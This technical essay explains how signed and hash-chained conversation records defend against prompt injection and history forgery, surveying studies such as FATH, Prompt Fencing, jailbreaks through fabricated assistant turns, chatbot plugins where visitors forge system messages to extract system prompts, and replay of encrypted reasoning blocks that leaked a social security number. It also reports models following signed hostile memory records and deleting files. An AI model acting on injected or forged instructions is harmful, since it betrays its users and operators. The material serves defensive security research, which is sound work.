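Role embeddings carry the server's record of who wrote each token, so they can only be as accurate as that record. Keeping it accurate is easy if every message reaches the server directly, but messages are often stored in a database, passed through several agents, or sent back by the client with each new request. Anyone with access along the way could change a word or a role. Authentication tags let the server detect such changes before it assigns roles.

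### Building a signed conversation

Suppose an online shop uses an agent that can issue refunds, and one conversation has five turns:

| Turn | Role | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | system | Ask the customer before issuing a refund. |
| 2 | user | Where is order 5512? |
| 3 | tool | Lost by the courier. Value $80. |
| 4 | assistant | The courier lost it. Shall I refund the $80? |
| 5 | user | No, please send a replacement. |

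Like the tag that protected the payment approval from replay, the tag for turn *i* covers the role, conversation and position as well as the content. It also covers the previous turn's tag:

*t*ᵢ = MAC(*k*, *s*, *i*, *r*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *s* is a random session identifier that the server chose, *r*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ are the role and content of turn *i*, and *t*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous turn's tag. Turn 1 has no previous tag, so it uses a fixed value such as zero. To check the conversation, a program recomputes every tag in order. Each tag depends on the one before it, so the last tag covers the whole conversation.

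The turn number fixes the order of messages, but the previous tag is also needed to tell branches of a conversation apart. Suppose the customer first answered "Yes, refund it", read the agent's confirmation in turn 6, and then went back and changed the answer to "No". Both answers are genuine user messages for turn 5 of the same session. Without the previous tag, an attacker could put the confirmation after the "No", and every tag would match. Including the previous tag prevents this because the confirmation then fits only after the "Yes".

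Anyone who holds a MAC key can make tags with it, so each role needs its own key, and the server must check each tag with the key for the claimed role. With digital signatures, the server would hold only the public keys, so someone who broke into it could not sign messages as the customer.

### Five attacks on the chain

| Attack | Example | What the check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Edited turn | "No" becomes "Yes" in turn 5 | The tag of turn 5 doesn't match |
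| Changed role | The courier's note becomes a user message | The tag of turn 3 doesn't match |
| Reordering | Turns 3 and 5 change places | The turn numbers and previous tags don't match |
| Deletion of the last turns | Turn 5 disappears | Every remaining tag matches |
| Replay in another session | All five turns appear in a new conversation | Every tag matches if the program reads *s* from the copied turns |

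Deleting turn 5 leaves a valid transcript because the tags on turns 1 to 4 were computed before turn 5 existed. The server can detect the deletion if it stores each session's latest turn number and tag outside the transcript, which takes only a few dozen bytes per session. A server that stores nothing can't detect it until the customer's next message arrives. The customer's app computes that message's tag from the tag of turn 5, so verification fails if turn 5 is missing. By then the agent may already have acted on the shortened conversation.

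To stop replay in another session, the server has to compare *s* with its own record of the current session. It also has to stop replay within a session, or an attacker could submit the same approved refund twice. Remembering the latest tag also prevents this, provided the server accepts only one next turn after each tag. This rule would break the buttons for editing a message or regenerating a reply, so an application that offers them has to register each new branch.

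*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* tests a simpler scheme for an agent's long-term memory. Every record has its own MAC, expires after 300 seconds, and contains a number that the checking program accepts only once. The program rejected all 750 bad records in the test, 150 each with the wrong key, altered content, an expired time, a reused number or no MAC. Because the MACs are not linked, the scheme can't detect when someone deletes a record, even from the middle. The paper suggests a Merkle tree, which summarizes a whole set of records in one hash, but doesn't build one.

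Freshness checks are also easy to get slightly wrong. In a separate test, a record dated ten minutes in the future passed because the program computed a negative age, which was below the age limit. Only someone who could already sign records could have exploited this. The program now rejects records dated more than five seconds in the future.

### Tags that the model has to respect

A tag has no effect unless something acts on it, and early proposals relied on the model to do so. *Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) replaced sensitive command words such as "delete" with unusual strings that only authorized users would know. The model had to obey the string and ignore the ordinary word. Despite the name, the string works like a password rather than a signature over a message, so anyone who learns it can use it for any command of that kind.

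FATH, a method that Wang, Wu and colleagues published later in 2024, splits authentication between the model and a program. The application creates secret tags for each request. The model answers every instruction it finds, including injected ones, and puts the user's secret tag on its answer to the user. The program then discards the other answers. It compares tags exactly, but the model assigns the tags to the answers.

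Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested FATH on AgentDojo in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*. Attack success fell from 69.4% to 2.8% on DeepSeek-Chat, from 44.4% to 13.9% on GPT-4o-mini, and from 69.4% to zero on GPT-5-Chat. With FATH, DeepSeek-Chat also completed fewer ordinary tasks.

*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) describes a later design that uses real signatures. An application wraps each part of the prompt in a text tag, called a fence, that gives the content's type, source, time and trust rating. A digital signature covers the content and all of these details. A program called a gateway checks the signatures before the prompt goes to the model and rejects the whole prompt if any signature is invalid. The model then reads the ratings. Current models weren't trained on fences, so the prompt begins with six rules, including one never to treat untrusted content as instructions.

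Peh had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate restaurant reviews from 1 to 5. Some reviews contained a fake end-of-review line and a "system note" with a request for a rating of 100. Without fences, this attack worked in 141 of 150 attempts on Claude and 119 of 150 on Gemini. With fences and rules, it never worked on either model.

The signatures can't explain this result, because none of these attacks tried to forge a fence. The fenced version differed from the plain one in both the tags and the rules, and no version had the same tags and rules without signatures. The experiment shows that two models followed clear instructions about one simple kind of attack. Peh tested the signatures only once, with a review that closed its own fence and opened a "trusted" one with a made-up signature. The gateway rejected the forged fence, as it would reject any fence with an invalid signature.

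Rejecting the whole prompt over one invalid fence lets a reviewer stop it from being processed by typing a fake fence, even if they can't forge a valid one. Peh leaves denial of service out of scope.

The signature also doesn't cover the session, the turn number or the previous tag. A trusted fence containing "this customer has passed the identity check" would therefore be valid in another customer's conversation. The timestamp could limit this, but Peh's checking procedure doesn't check the fence's age. Adding the session to the signature would conflict with Peh's recommendation to sign fixed instructions once and reuse them in many prompts. An application could keep reusable fences for fixed instructions and tie everything else to a session.

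### Why code has to do the checking

Checking a MAC requires an exact calculation with a secret key. SHA-256, the hash function that most of these proposals use, puts each block of input through 64 rounds of arithmetic, and a mistake in any round makes the result useless. Changing one letter of a message changes its tag completely, so a nearly correct tag is still wrong. A model that reads a tag instead of calculating it makes a learned judgement about whether the text looks authentic, which an attacker can try to influence with other text.

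A model's answer comes from what it learned rather than from the calculation, even if the model is set to give the same answer to the same input every time. So the problem isn't quite that models are probabilistic, which is how Peh explains the difference.

A capable model might avoid this by working through the calculation in writing, but that would take thousands of steps without an error. To check a MAC, the model would also need the secret key in its input, where an attacker could try to make the model reveal it. Using public-key signatures instead would remove that danger, but checking them would still require a long calculation.

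The model could instead run a program that checks the tag. The program's answer would be reliable, but it would return to the model as a tool result, in the same sequence as the message. An attacker could write "signature valid" in a web page, and the model would have to distinguish that text from the program's answer.

Code outside the model has to check a message's signature and act on the result, by rejecting the message or fixing its role. The text that passes then becomes tokens, and the role label is the only sign of the check's outcome that reaches the model. A signature therefore makes sure that the server has the right role, but the server still needs reserved tokens or role embeddings to mark that role in the model's input.

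### Checking before the model runs

*A2AS*, a framework by Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025), applies this order to AI agents. Code checks that an outside input is authentic and unaltered before the model processes it, much as web services check signed requests. A prompt template then wraps user commands and tool responses in different text tags. The template also includes a tag for integrity hashes, along with written instructions to reject malicious input.

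After the check, however, *A2AS* relies on the model's reasoning to respect the tags. Neelou and colleagues criticize earlier defences of this kind because consistent protection is hard to achieve across models, and the same criticism applies to this part of their framework. The hashes may help someone audit the conversation later, but the model can't verify them. The 2025 paper introduces the design and a plan to make it an industry standard.

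Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose a chain close to the one in the refund example. It covers an agent's stored state, such as its conversation history and intermediate results. After each tool call, the system computes

*H*ₙ₊₁ = SHA256(*H*ₙ, *σ*, result)

where *σ* is the agent's signature on the request to the tool. SHA-256 by itself uses no key, so an attacker who changed a stored result could recompute all the later hashes. The protection comes from the signatures, since the tool signs its result too. Every request also includes a sequence number, which the system compares with the current one to detect old requests.

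They also sign the instructions that an agent writes for itself. A user might ask for an analysis of quarterly sales, and the agent might turn this into a search of one particular report. The new instruction carries the signature and text of the user's request, along with a policy that lists allowed and denied resources. The agent can add restrictions to this policy but can't remove any:

allowed(new) = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(organization)

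denied(new) = denied(parent) ∪ denied(tool) ∪ denied(organization)

If the user's request denies access to passwords, every instruction derived from it does too, however many steps later. The proof is short, because an intersection never adds members and a union never removes them. The proof covers only how policies combine, and Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that the system will enforce an incomplete or mistaken policy as strictly as a good one.

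The paper reports that the system detected all 24 attack variants in six categories, with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead. It doesn't name the models or give the number of trials, so these figures are hard to assess. Some of the defences are not cryptographic. The defence against requests that reword a forbidden goal uses a language model to compare the new instruction with the user's original one, so it still relies on a learned judgement.

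The design checks the policy when the agent calls a tool, so it limits what the agent does more than what the model reads. If injected text in a web page leads the agent to write a harmful instruction, the agent signs that instruction with its own key. The signature is valid, so only the policy can stop the instruction.

### From a verified message back to tokens

The checking program can determine the role with certainty, but some designs then pass it to the model in a form that other text could imitate. Prompt Fencing writes the trust rating in ordinary text. In the sandbox tests of *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, a record that passed the check reached the model as an assistant message, with wording that called it a verified memory record. If a web page contained the same wording, the model would have no reliable way to tell it from a verified record.

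In a stronger design, the program would remove the tags and fences after the check, and the server would then mark the role with reserved tokens or role embeddings. The template and tokenizer run after the check, so they need their own protection, such as a signature on the template file.

The program must also pass on exactly the text it checked. The sandbox software built the model's input from the original string rather than from the stored record it had approved. The test could therefore show that the software rejected bad records, but not that the model received only authenticated text.

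Even a correct label may not protect a model. Edelman and colleagues found that forged requests inside correctly labelled tool results often fooled the models they tested.

### Checking before an action runs

Weng and colleagues put the check at the point where the agent acts. Their system is meant for office procedures with steps that staff can write down in advance, such as preparing a quarterly report. For each step, a staff member writes a template *T* that names a tool and the arguments it may receive. Software then links the *n* templates from last to first:

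*B*ₙ = (*T*ₙ, 0)

*B*ᵢ = (*T*ᵢ, *H*(*B*ᵢ₊₁))

*H* is a hash function. The staff member signs only *H*(*B*₁) and *n*. Changing any template changes its hash and every hash back to *H*(*B*₁), so the signature no longer matches. The signature also covers the number of steps, so it shows whether someone has cut off the last ones. This method doesn't work for conversations, because nobody knows at turn 1 what turn 5 will contain.

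When the procedure runs, a program checks the signature and releases one template at a time. When the model proposes a tool call, the program compares the arguments with the template and blocks the call if they don't fit. Account numbers and web addresses must match exactly. The program ignores the order of some lists, but it still counts duplicates in a list of invoices.

Weng and colleagues prove that an attacker who gets an unauthorized call past this check must have forged a signature or found two inputs with the same hash, both of which are infeasible. The proof assumes that untrusted text can never count as part of the signed plan. It also takes the templates as given, so any call a template allows is authorized, even if an attacker suggested it.

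They tested the system on AgentDojo. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, signed plan | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, signed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 69.4 | 0.0 | 55.6 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.4 | 8.3 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5 Reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 63.9 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 69.4 | 0.0 | 30.6 | 50.0 |

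These rates are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests there may have been as few as 36 runs per model. Small differences between the rates mean little, but the drops from 69.4% to zero are too large to be chance.

A second test used 85 cases in which the attacker didn't need a new tool, so a rule that only listed permitted tools would not have stopped the attack. For example, the user wanted to pay an $85 bill, and the injected text asked the agent to pay $500 to someone else with the same payment tool. Without a defence, the attack worked in 51.8% of cases on DeepSeek-Chat, 100% on GPT-4o-mini and 9.4% on GPT-5 Reasoning. The last figure is low mainly because GPT-5 Reasoning produced only 12 valid tool calls, of which 8 had the attacker's arguments. With signed plans, the success rate was zero on all three models.

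In both tests the attacker changed what tools returned but left the signed plan alone. The results therefore show the value of comparing arguments with a fixed plan, but the evidence for the signature comes from the proof. Progent, an earlier system that restricts tool calls with policies but has no signed plan, also stopped every attack when both systems ran on the model Kimi 2.6. The signature matters when the plan passes through places where an attacker could alter it.

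Comparing arguments is harder when a name can refer to something unexpected. In the sandbox tests in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, an agent had permission to delete files in one folder, which contained a link to a folder outside it. Models tried to delete files through the link 34 times. A check that followed the link first blocked every attempt, while one that only compared the text of the path would have allowed them all.

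### Whether checking actions is enough

If code blocks every unauthorized action, it may seem not to matter whether the model correctly identifies who wrote its input. Weng and colleagues take roughly this view. They try to stop attackers from using the model to act outside the plan, but not from taking it over. In one test, a gradient attack made Llama-3-8B call the attacker's tool in 76% of cases, and the program rejected all of those calls.

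But an agent's reply can do harm without any tool call. The remaining 8.3% for GPT-4o-mini came entirely from one AgentDojo task, in which the attacker succeeds if the reply mentions the Riverside View Hotel, so the program had no action to block. Nor would it block a biased summary, false medical advice or unsafe code that a person later runs. To prevent this, the model has to recognize that the recommendation came from a web page and not from the user.

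Checking actions also requires someone to know the right actions in advance. Weng and colleagues exclude open-ended agents, such as research and coding assistants, for this reason. A programmer who asks an agent to find and fix a bug can't list the files it will need to edit. A looser policy could restrict the agent to one project, but the model would still decide which instructions to follow there.

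Tighter plans leave fewer choices to the model but make the agent somewhat less useful. On 30 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, an agent without a defence fully completed five tasks when there was no attack and followed the injected instructions in six under attack. With signed plans, it fully completed four tasks when there was no attack and never followed the injected instructions under attack. Its average score for partly completed work without an attack fell from 32.8% to 26.9%.

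Action checks are the better protection for irreversible steps such as payments and deletions, because they work even when the model is wrong about who is speaking. They limit the damage when a role label is missing or ignored, but the model still needs the label for any action the checks allow.

### Hostile content with a valid signature

An honest program may sign text that an attacker wrote, as when the company server signs an altered wiki page. In computer security, such a program is called a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone without that authority gets it to act on their behalf.

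*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, which first appeared in August 2026, measured the difference between forged and wrongly signed messages. The agents had a tool that deleted files. One program discarded memory records without a valid MAC, and another blocked deletions without a valid permission token, a signed pass that the model couldn't create. With both programs in place, four models were attacked through three channels, with 150 trials for each combination of model and channel. No unauthorized deletions ran, while at least 99.3% of authorized deletions did.

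A corrected version from October explains that results like these follow from the design. A forged record never reaches the model, and a call without a token never reaches the tool, so zero deletions means the software worked and doesn't measure how well the models resist attacks. The protection also covers only the channels that the program checks. If only memory is signed, an attacker could put the same false message in a tool result.

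The outcome changed when a legitimate program signed the attacker's text, because the MAC was valid and the record reached the model. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 each tried to carry out the hostile instruction in all 100 trials, and GPT-5-nano tried in 62. The token check stopped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-nano. The action requested of the other two didn't require a token, and it reached the tool in 38% of trials with GPT-4.1-mini and 100% with GPT-4.1-nano.

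The October version added sandbox tests in which an agent could delete real files. When the agent had no token, the program blocked every deletion requested in a signed hostile record. When the agent had a token for one folder, the program blocked all 83 attempts to delete files outside it. But when the record named a file inside the folder, the agent deleted it in 31 of 42 trials. The checks correctly established that the record came from an authorized program, the token was valid, and the file was in the permitted folder, but they could not show whether the user wanted the file deleted.

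One remedy is to refuse all dangerous requests from certain sources. In a simulation with three models, such a rule reduced the attack success rate from 18.5% to zero, but it also blocked every legitimate request for a privileged action that came from a user or a tool.

Signing a narrower claim is more useful. A program that saves a web page to memory can accurately sign the text as coming from that page, but not as an instruction from the user or the operator. If the tag covers the original source and the server keeps the tool role when the text returns from memory, storing the page gives it no added authority. An agent that copies the page's instruction into a new message must also preserve the source, which He and colleagues' coding agents failed to do.

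## Who keeps the conversation history

A model keeps nothing from earlier requests, so the request for turn 6 of the refund conversation must include turns 1 to 5. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, re-sends the system prompt, every earlier message and every tool result each time the user types something, according to Anthropic's documentation. Whoever stores the earlier turns between requests has history custody and can change them before the model reads them again.

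### The client writes the assistant's past

A stateless API treats every request as new. OpenAI's guide to conversation state gives the example of a knock-knock joke, in which the client sends the lines so far as alternating user and assistant messages and the model supplies the next line. The assistant's earlier lines are ordinary text in that request, and the request would look exactly the same if the client had invented them.

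OpenAI's API reference page *Compact a response* describes assistant messages as "presumed to have been generated by the model" in earlier interactions. Developers have good reasons to write such messages themselves, such as shortening a long conversation, bringing in turns from another company's model, or showing the model a sample answer in the right format.

A false assistant turn can do harm even though OpenAI's Model Spec gives assistant messages no authority of their own, because a model tends to carry on from what looks like its own earlier reply. In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) sent 18 models conversations with fabricated assistant turns, which made it seem that the model had already agreed to discuss a forbidden topic. They tried 11 kinds of sensitive request five times each and counted the attack as successful for a kind of request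 if any of the five attempts worked. Only the two Llama-2 models resisted all 11.

Russinovich and Salem gave no results for the same requests without the fabricated turns, so the test doesn't show how much the forgery helped. Some of the requests, such as one for a rant full of swear words, might have succeeded anyway.

They proposed two remedies. The provider can store the history itself, which prevents the client from rewriting it but could be expensive for a service with many users. Alternatively, the provider can sign the history and let the client keep it, so that the server detects any change when the client sends it back. A chain of tags like the one for the refund conversation would do this. Neither remedy works on a downloaded model, because its user controls the whole input. For such models, Russinovich and Salem suggest building the signature check into the model, but a model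 can't do that calculation reliably.

### Website visitors with the powers of a client

The client of a model's API is usually a business, which has little reason to forge messages to its own chatbot. Strangers may have a reason, so forgery becomes a concern if the business lets them keep the conversation history.

Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, studied 17 plugins that add a chatbot to a website. They found these plugins on 10,417 sites in August 2024 and on 17,474 in April 2025. Three plugins hold a connection open for the whole conversation, which preserves its state. The other 14 send each message as a separate web request and need somewhere to keep the earlier ones. Some store them on the website's or the plugin company's server, and some use a storage feature of the model provider. Eight plugins, on about 8,000 sites, leave the history in the visitor's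 browser, which sends all or part of it back with each new message. None of the eight checked whether the visitor had changed it.

A visitor could therefore rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies. With seven of the eight plugins, a visitor could also insert a system message, which the model would treat as coming from the site's owner. These abilities gave visitors nearly the same control as an API client.

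The researchers tried this on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin, asking each chatbot to reveal its system prompt. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites, compared with 56% when they forged a system message and 55% when they forged an assistant message.

They also built a simulated sales chatbot whose instructions they could vary. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five OpenAI models with ten runs each. "Strict" instructions told the chatbot to refuse anything outside its job.

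| Attacker's goal | Owner's instructions | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | User message only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | basic | 54 | 34 | 12 |
| Reveal the system prompt | strict | 60 | 26 | 0 |
| Get free help with coding | basic | 98 | 52 | 0 |
| Get free help with coding | strict | 62 | 22 | 0 |
| Get free help with coding | strict, with a ban on coding | 24 | 0 | 0 |
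| Misuse a notification tool | basic | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| Misuse a notification tool | strict | 40 | 34 | 0 |

Overall, Kaya and colleagues report that attacks using a forged history succeeded three to eight times as often as those using ordinary user messages. Better instructions reduced the coding attacks but didn't protect the notification tool. Forging the history gave no advantage where a model already obeyed the visitor. Three Gemini models misused the notification tool in every run after an ordinary user message, so verifying the history would have made no difference.

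After the researchers reported the flaw, the most popular plugin fixed it. The second most popular remained vulnerable but began logging a warning when it detected a forgery. A complete fix doesn't need the model provider's help, because every genuine reply passes through the website's or the plugin company's server before it reaches the browser. That server could store the reply or attach a tag to it.

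### Three ways to divide custody

| Arrangement | What the client can change | What the server must keep |
|---|---|---|
| The server stores the history | no stored turn | every conversation |
| The client carries the history in the open | every past turn | nothing |
| The client carries sealed parts | everything outside the sealed parts | a secret key |

A sealed part is text that the server protects with authenticated encryption before sending it to the client. The client cannot read the text, and the server can detect any changes to it, but the client can still leave it out or send it back in the wrong place. The large providers use more than one of these arrangements, sometimes in the same conversation.

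### Conversations stored by OpenAI

OpenAI offers two ways to store conversation history on its servers. In the Conversations API, a developer creates a conversation object with a permanent identifier and includes that identifier in later requests instead of repeating the history. The object can hold messages, tool calls and tool outputs. In response chaining, each request includes the identifier of the previous response, and the server supplies the earlier turns. A new chain can also fork from an earlier response, for example when a user goes back and tries a different question.

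A developer message in the first request stays in the chain of stored turns. Top-level instructions apply only to the request that contains them, so a developer can set rules for a single reply without changing the stored turns.

Storage prevents a client from rewriting a stored turn, but it doesn't establish who wrote the turn. Because the input format accepts messages with the assistant role, a client could include an invented reply in a new request and have it stored alongside genuine ones. To prevent its visitors from doing this, an application has to assemble the requests on its own server and assign the user role to everything visitors type. It also has to check that a conversation identifier belongs to the visitor who presents it, or one visitor could continue another's conversation.

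OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default, and developers can turn storage off for any response. Items in a conversation object have no such time limit. OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens in a chain again with each request, so storing the history on its servers doesn't reduce input charges. The client may also still need to keep a copy. If the server can't find an earlier response when a client is using a long-lived connection, OpenAI advises starting a new chain and sending the full context.

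### Reasoning that the client carries but cannot read

Providers of reasoning models don't want to publish the reasoning their models produce before answering, but a model may need it again later, especially after pausing for a tool result. If the server stores nothing, the client has to keep the reasoning and send it back, so the providers encrypt it. OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning items by default, and developers who manage their own history should send them all back. Google also gives users encrypted reasoning, according to Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026).

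Anthropic calls its version a thinking block. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, each block has a readable field, which contains a summary or is empty, and a "signature" field, which contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When the client returns the block, the server decrypts this copy and puts the original reasoning in the model's input. The server ignores any text the client adds to an empty readable field.

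The name "signature" is misleading. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) tested the field and found no sign of a digital signature. The field appears to use authenticated encryption, so only the provider can check it. That is enough, because only the provider needs to know that the reasoning is genuine. A block that passes the check came from the provider's own servers, but the provider has no such evidence for the assistant's visible replies.

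### A genuine block in the wrong conversation

Green published these tests in May 2026, after an error message from Claude mentioned a signature. Changing any protected part of a block from OpenAI or Anthropic produced an error. But both providers' servers accepted an unaltered old block later in the same session, in a different session, and in a session on a different account. OpenAI's servers also accepted blocks from a different model. Green inferred that each provider probably protected all customers' reasoning with a single global key.

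A server could accept a replayed block without the block influencing the model, and most replayed blocks had no visible effect. But in one test with GPT-5.5, a session on one account reasoned about a social security number, and Green replayed its encrypted reasoning in a new session on another account. The same number appeared in the reply, although it was not in the new prompt. Attempts to extract more valuable secrets mostly failed. If the first session had instructions to keep the data from the user, the model usually followed them in the second session too.

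The encryption proved that the model had produced the reasoning, but not that the reasoning belonged to this conversation. Green saw a risk that visitors to an application with a public chat window might smuggle structured data into its requests and so add reasoning from elsewhere. The model would then receive this text as its own private reasoning. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce Green's results. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its documentation. Green nonetheless advised both companies to make reasoning blocks unusable in other sessions and accounts.

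By August, a group of researchers that included the security company Snyk had recovered hidden reasoning in readable form by exploiting the lack of a link between blocks and conversations.

### Tying reasoning to what came before it

Anthropic's newer models have a rule that rejects most such replays. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a notice to API customers, describes a check on every thinking block that a client sends back. Let *P*(*b*) be everything that preceded block *b* when the model wrote it: the system prompt, the tool descriptions and all earlier messages. Let *P*′(*b*) be everything that precedes it in the new request. The server accepts the block only if

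*P*′(*b*) = *P*(*b*)

If the two differ, the server returns an error. Developers can instead have the server drop the block, and the model then answers without that part of its earlier reasoning.

| Claude models | Accounts to which the check applies |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | all |
| Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 | those created on or after August 31, 2026 |

Anthropic's developer guide, titled *Preserved thinking* like the notice, also lists Mythos 5.1 among the models with this check. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, any request that sets the option for handling mismatches gets the check, so older accounts can opt in.

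Under a second rule, a thinking block on Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one, such as another account of the same organization. The server drops blocks from any other account without returning an error.

Anthropic says the purpose is to prevent distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to its notice, a user could edit the conversation before a thinking block to get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. Some distillers did this with thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic applied the check to new accounts first because most of the abuse came from them. The account rule makes transcripts less useful to distillers after a ban. It also protects customers if a transcript leaks, because the encrypted reasoning may contain private information that nobody can see by inspecting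 the transcript.

The check compares text and doesn't identify a session. If someone copies a whole conversation into a new session, blocks included, everything before each block is unchanged and all the blocks pass. The chain of tags for the refund agent prevented this with a session identifier. Anthropic's looser rule makes it easy to resume a saved conversation or to let two branches share an opening. It still stops the kind of replay that Green demonstrated, in which a block appeared after unrelated messages.

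OpenAI has moved in a similar direction, at least in its advice. In its guide, it now asks developers who send back reasoning items to "preserve the history that produced them". An earlier version of the guide, with examples for GPT-6 Astra, did not include this sentence.

### What a client can still change

Preserved thinking covers much less of the visible conversation than it may seem to. Suppose the refund agent runs on Fable 5.2 and writes two thinking blocks, *R*₁ before it looks up the order and *R*₂ after the courier's note arrives, just before it asks the customer about a refund. The table applies the documented rule to four changes a client could make before the next request.

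| Change | *R*₁ | *R*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| The system message no longer tells the agent to ask first | fails | fails |
| The courier's note gives the value as $800, not $80 | passes | fails |
| The agent's question becomes "I have refunded the $80" | passes | passes |
| The customer's "No" becomes "Yes" | passes | passes |

The last two changes come after both blocks, so neither block is evidence against them. The model's next thinking block would be tied to the altered version, and the client would have to keep sending that version to avoid an error.

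A client can also avoid the check by sending no thinking blocks. It must return them while a tool call is in progress, but it may omit those from earlier turns as long as it doesn't remove a block between two that it keeps. One of Anthropic's suggested repairs for a request that fails the check is to remove all the thinking and keep the other content of each turn, which lets the edited text through.

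The absence of a thinking block isn't suspicious either, because Claude skips its reasoning when a request is simple, and on Haiku 5.5 developers can switch reasoning off at most effort settings. If a client invents an entire conversation without thinking blocks, the server has nothing to compare. Anthropic also documents a legitimate use of assistant text that Claude didn't write. When another provider's model takes a turn, its text and tool calls go into the history that Claude reads next.

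The problem that Russinovich and Salem described therefore remains for visible text. A provider could solve it by sealing every reply and rejecting assistant messages without a seal, but this would also block sample answers and turns from other companies' models. Less strictly, it could accept unsealed messages under a separate role label, so that the model could distinguish its own replies from client-supplied ones. The model would still have to treat the two labels differently.

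The rules are stricter for the reply that the model is about to write. Older Claude models let an API client supply its opening words unless thinking is on, but Claude 4.6 and later models, as well as Claude Mythos Preview, reject such requests. A client using these newer models can still invent a complete earlier reply but can't begin the current one. Someone who hosts a downloaded model can do both.

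Sealing would also not distinguish the model's own statements from words a user told it to say. If the model repeats a sentence at a user's request, the resulting assistant message is genuine and would pass any check.

### Privacy

A provider that stores all conversations has to protect them all, and some customers choose an API because it stores nothing. Encrypted reasoning was partly a response to this, since it lets the server continue the reasoning later without storing the conversation. Green noted that if one rarely changed key protects every customer's encrypted reasoning, a customer who has paid for zero data retention still depends on that key staying secret. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two of Anthropic's most capable models, are available with zero data retention only if Anthropic expressly authorizes it.

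Encryption also doesn't hide how long the reasoning is. Green gave a model a secret bit and asked it to do a long calculation if the bit was 1 and a short one if it was 0. The visible answer was the same in both cases, but the size of the encrypted block and the response time each revealed the bit. Neither binding the block to its conversation nor storing the history on the server prevents this.

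### Editing and moving a conversation

Long conversations eventually exceed the amount of text a model can read, so applications replace older turns with a summary, which is called compaction. If the client writes the summary and keeps the most recent turns word for word, the thinking blocks in those turns fail the check because the text before them has changed. Anthropic expects this to be the most common reason that existing applications need changes. OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many providers' models, points out that a client avoids this problem if it sends only the summary and the next user message.

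Anthropic's alternatives let the client change what the model reads without changing the transcript. The server can write the summary itself. A developer can add or remove tools during a conversation through new entries, which leave the original tool list unchanged. A temporary system message can apply to one turn and then disappear from the model's input, although the client keeps sending it. All of these methods make the history append-only, so the client adds to the end and never edits earlier entries.

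An append-only history helps authentication but makes some repairs harder. Suppose an application finds an injected instruction in a tool result from an hour ago. Anthropic advises developers who delete such text to delete every later thinking block as well, and gives the same advice for passwords and personal data. The model then loses an hour of its own reasoning, which can make its next replies slower and more expensive. A client that kept the whole history in plain text could delete only the injected lines, though later replies might still repeat them.

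Sealed reasoning also ties customers to their provider. They can send the visible turns to any model, but only the provider that encrypted the reasoning can read it. Even between Anthropic's models, reasoning may transfer in only one direction. On Anthropic's own API, Fable 5.1 can read reasoning from Opus 5.5, but not the reverse. Anthropic describes such limits as another defence against distillation, because they keep the reasoning of its more advanced models away from models with weaker safeguards. A blocked transfer causes no error, and the reasoning becomes usable again if the conversation returns to the model that produced it.

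The signature check can reject genuine content. Anthropic's incident report *Elevated errors* (2026) says that on January 23, 2026, thinking blocks from one platform stopped working on another. Claude worked normally through Anthropic's own API, Amazon and Google, but customers who moved conversations between them got errors about invalid signatures. The fix took effect the same morning, but blocks issued before it could still cause errors on other platforms. Customers could work around the fault by leaving out the reasoning, which would not have been possible if the visible messages had been signed in a similar way.

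### When the stored copy changes

Storing a conversation on the server protects it only if nobody alters the server's copy. An intruder in the database, or a faulty program with write access, could change an old reply just as a website visitor could in Kaya and colleagues' study. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, tested integrity checks on stored histories. The checks caught all 126 changes for each model tested and raised no false alarms.

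As with signed memory records, the design guarantees a perfect score, which covers only changes to storage. The researchers used a separate source check for retrieved documents. When they split false claims among several harmless-looking fragments, the claims got past every check.

These checks also don't stop the server's operator from changing a record and computing a new tag. This rarely affects the model, but it matters when a conversation becomes evidence. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that courts have already received chat records in criminal and civil cases, and that the authenticity of those records depended on seized devices, admissions or trust in the platform's logs.

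### A transcript that neither side can falsify alone

VCT stands for Verifiable Conversation Transcript. Its basic unit is a question *Q* with the model's answer *A*. For each such pair, the system computes

*h* = Hash(*h*ₚ, *Q*, *A*, model settings, files, time)

where *h*ₚ is the hash of the previous pair in the conversation. As in the refund chain, changing an old pair changes every hash after it. If the user edits a question or asks for a new answer, the conversation splits into two branches with the same earlier history.

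The system then uses a Merkle tree to combine the last hash of every branch into a single hash for the conversation, and a second tree to combine the hashes of all the account's conversations. The user and the server both sign the resulting hash, so one pair of signatures covers everything in the account. A device only needs to keep the latest signed hash and its keys, not the conversations.

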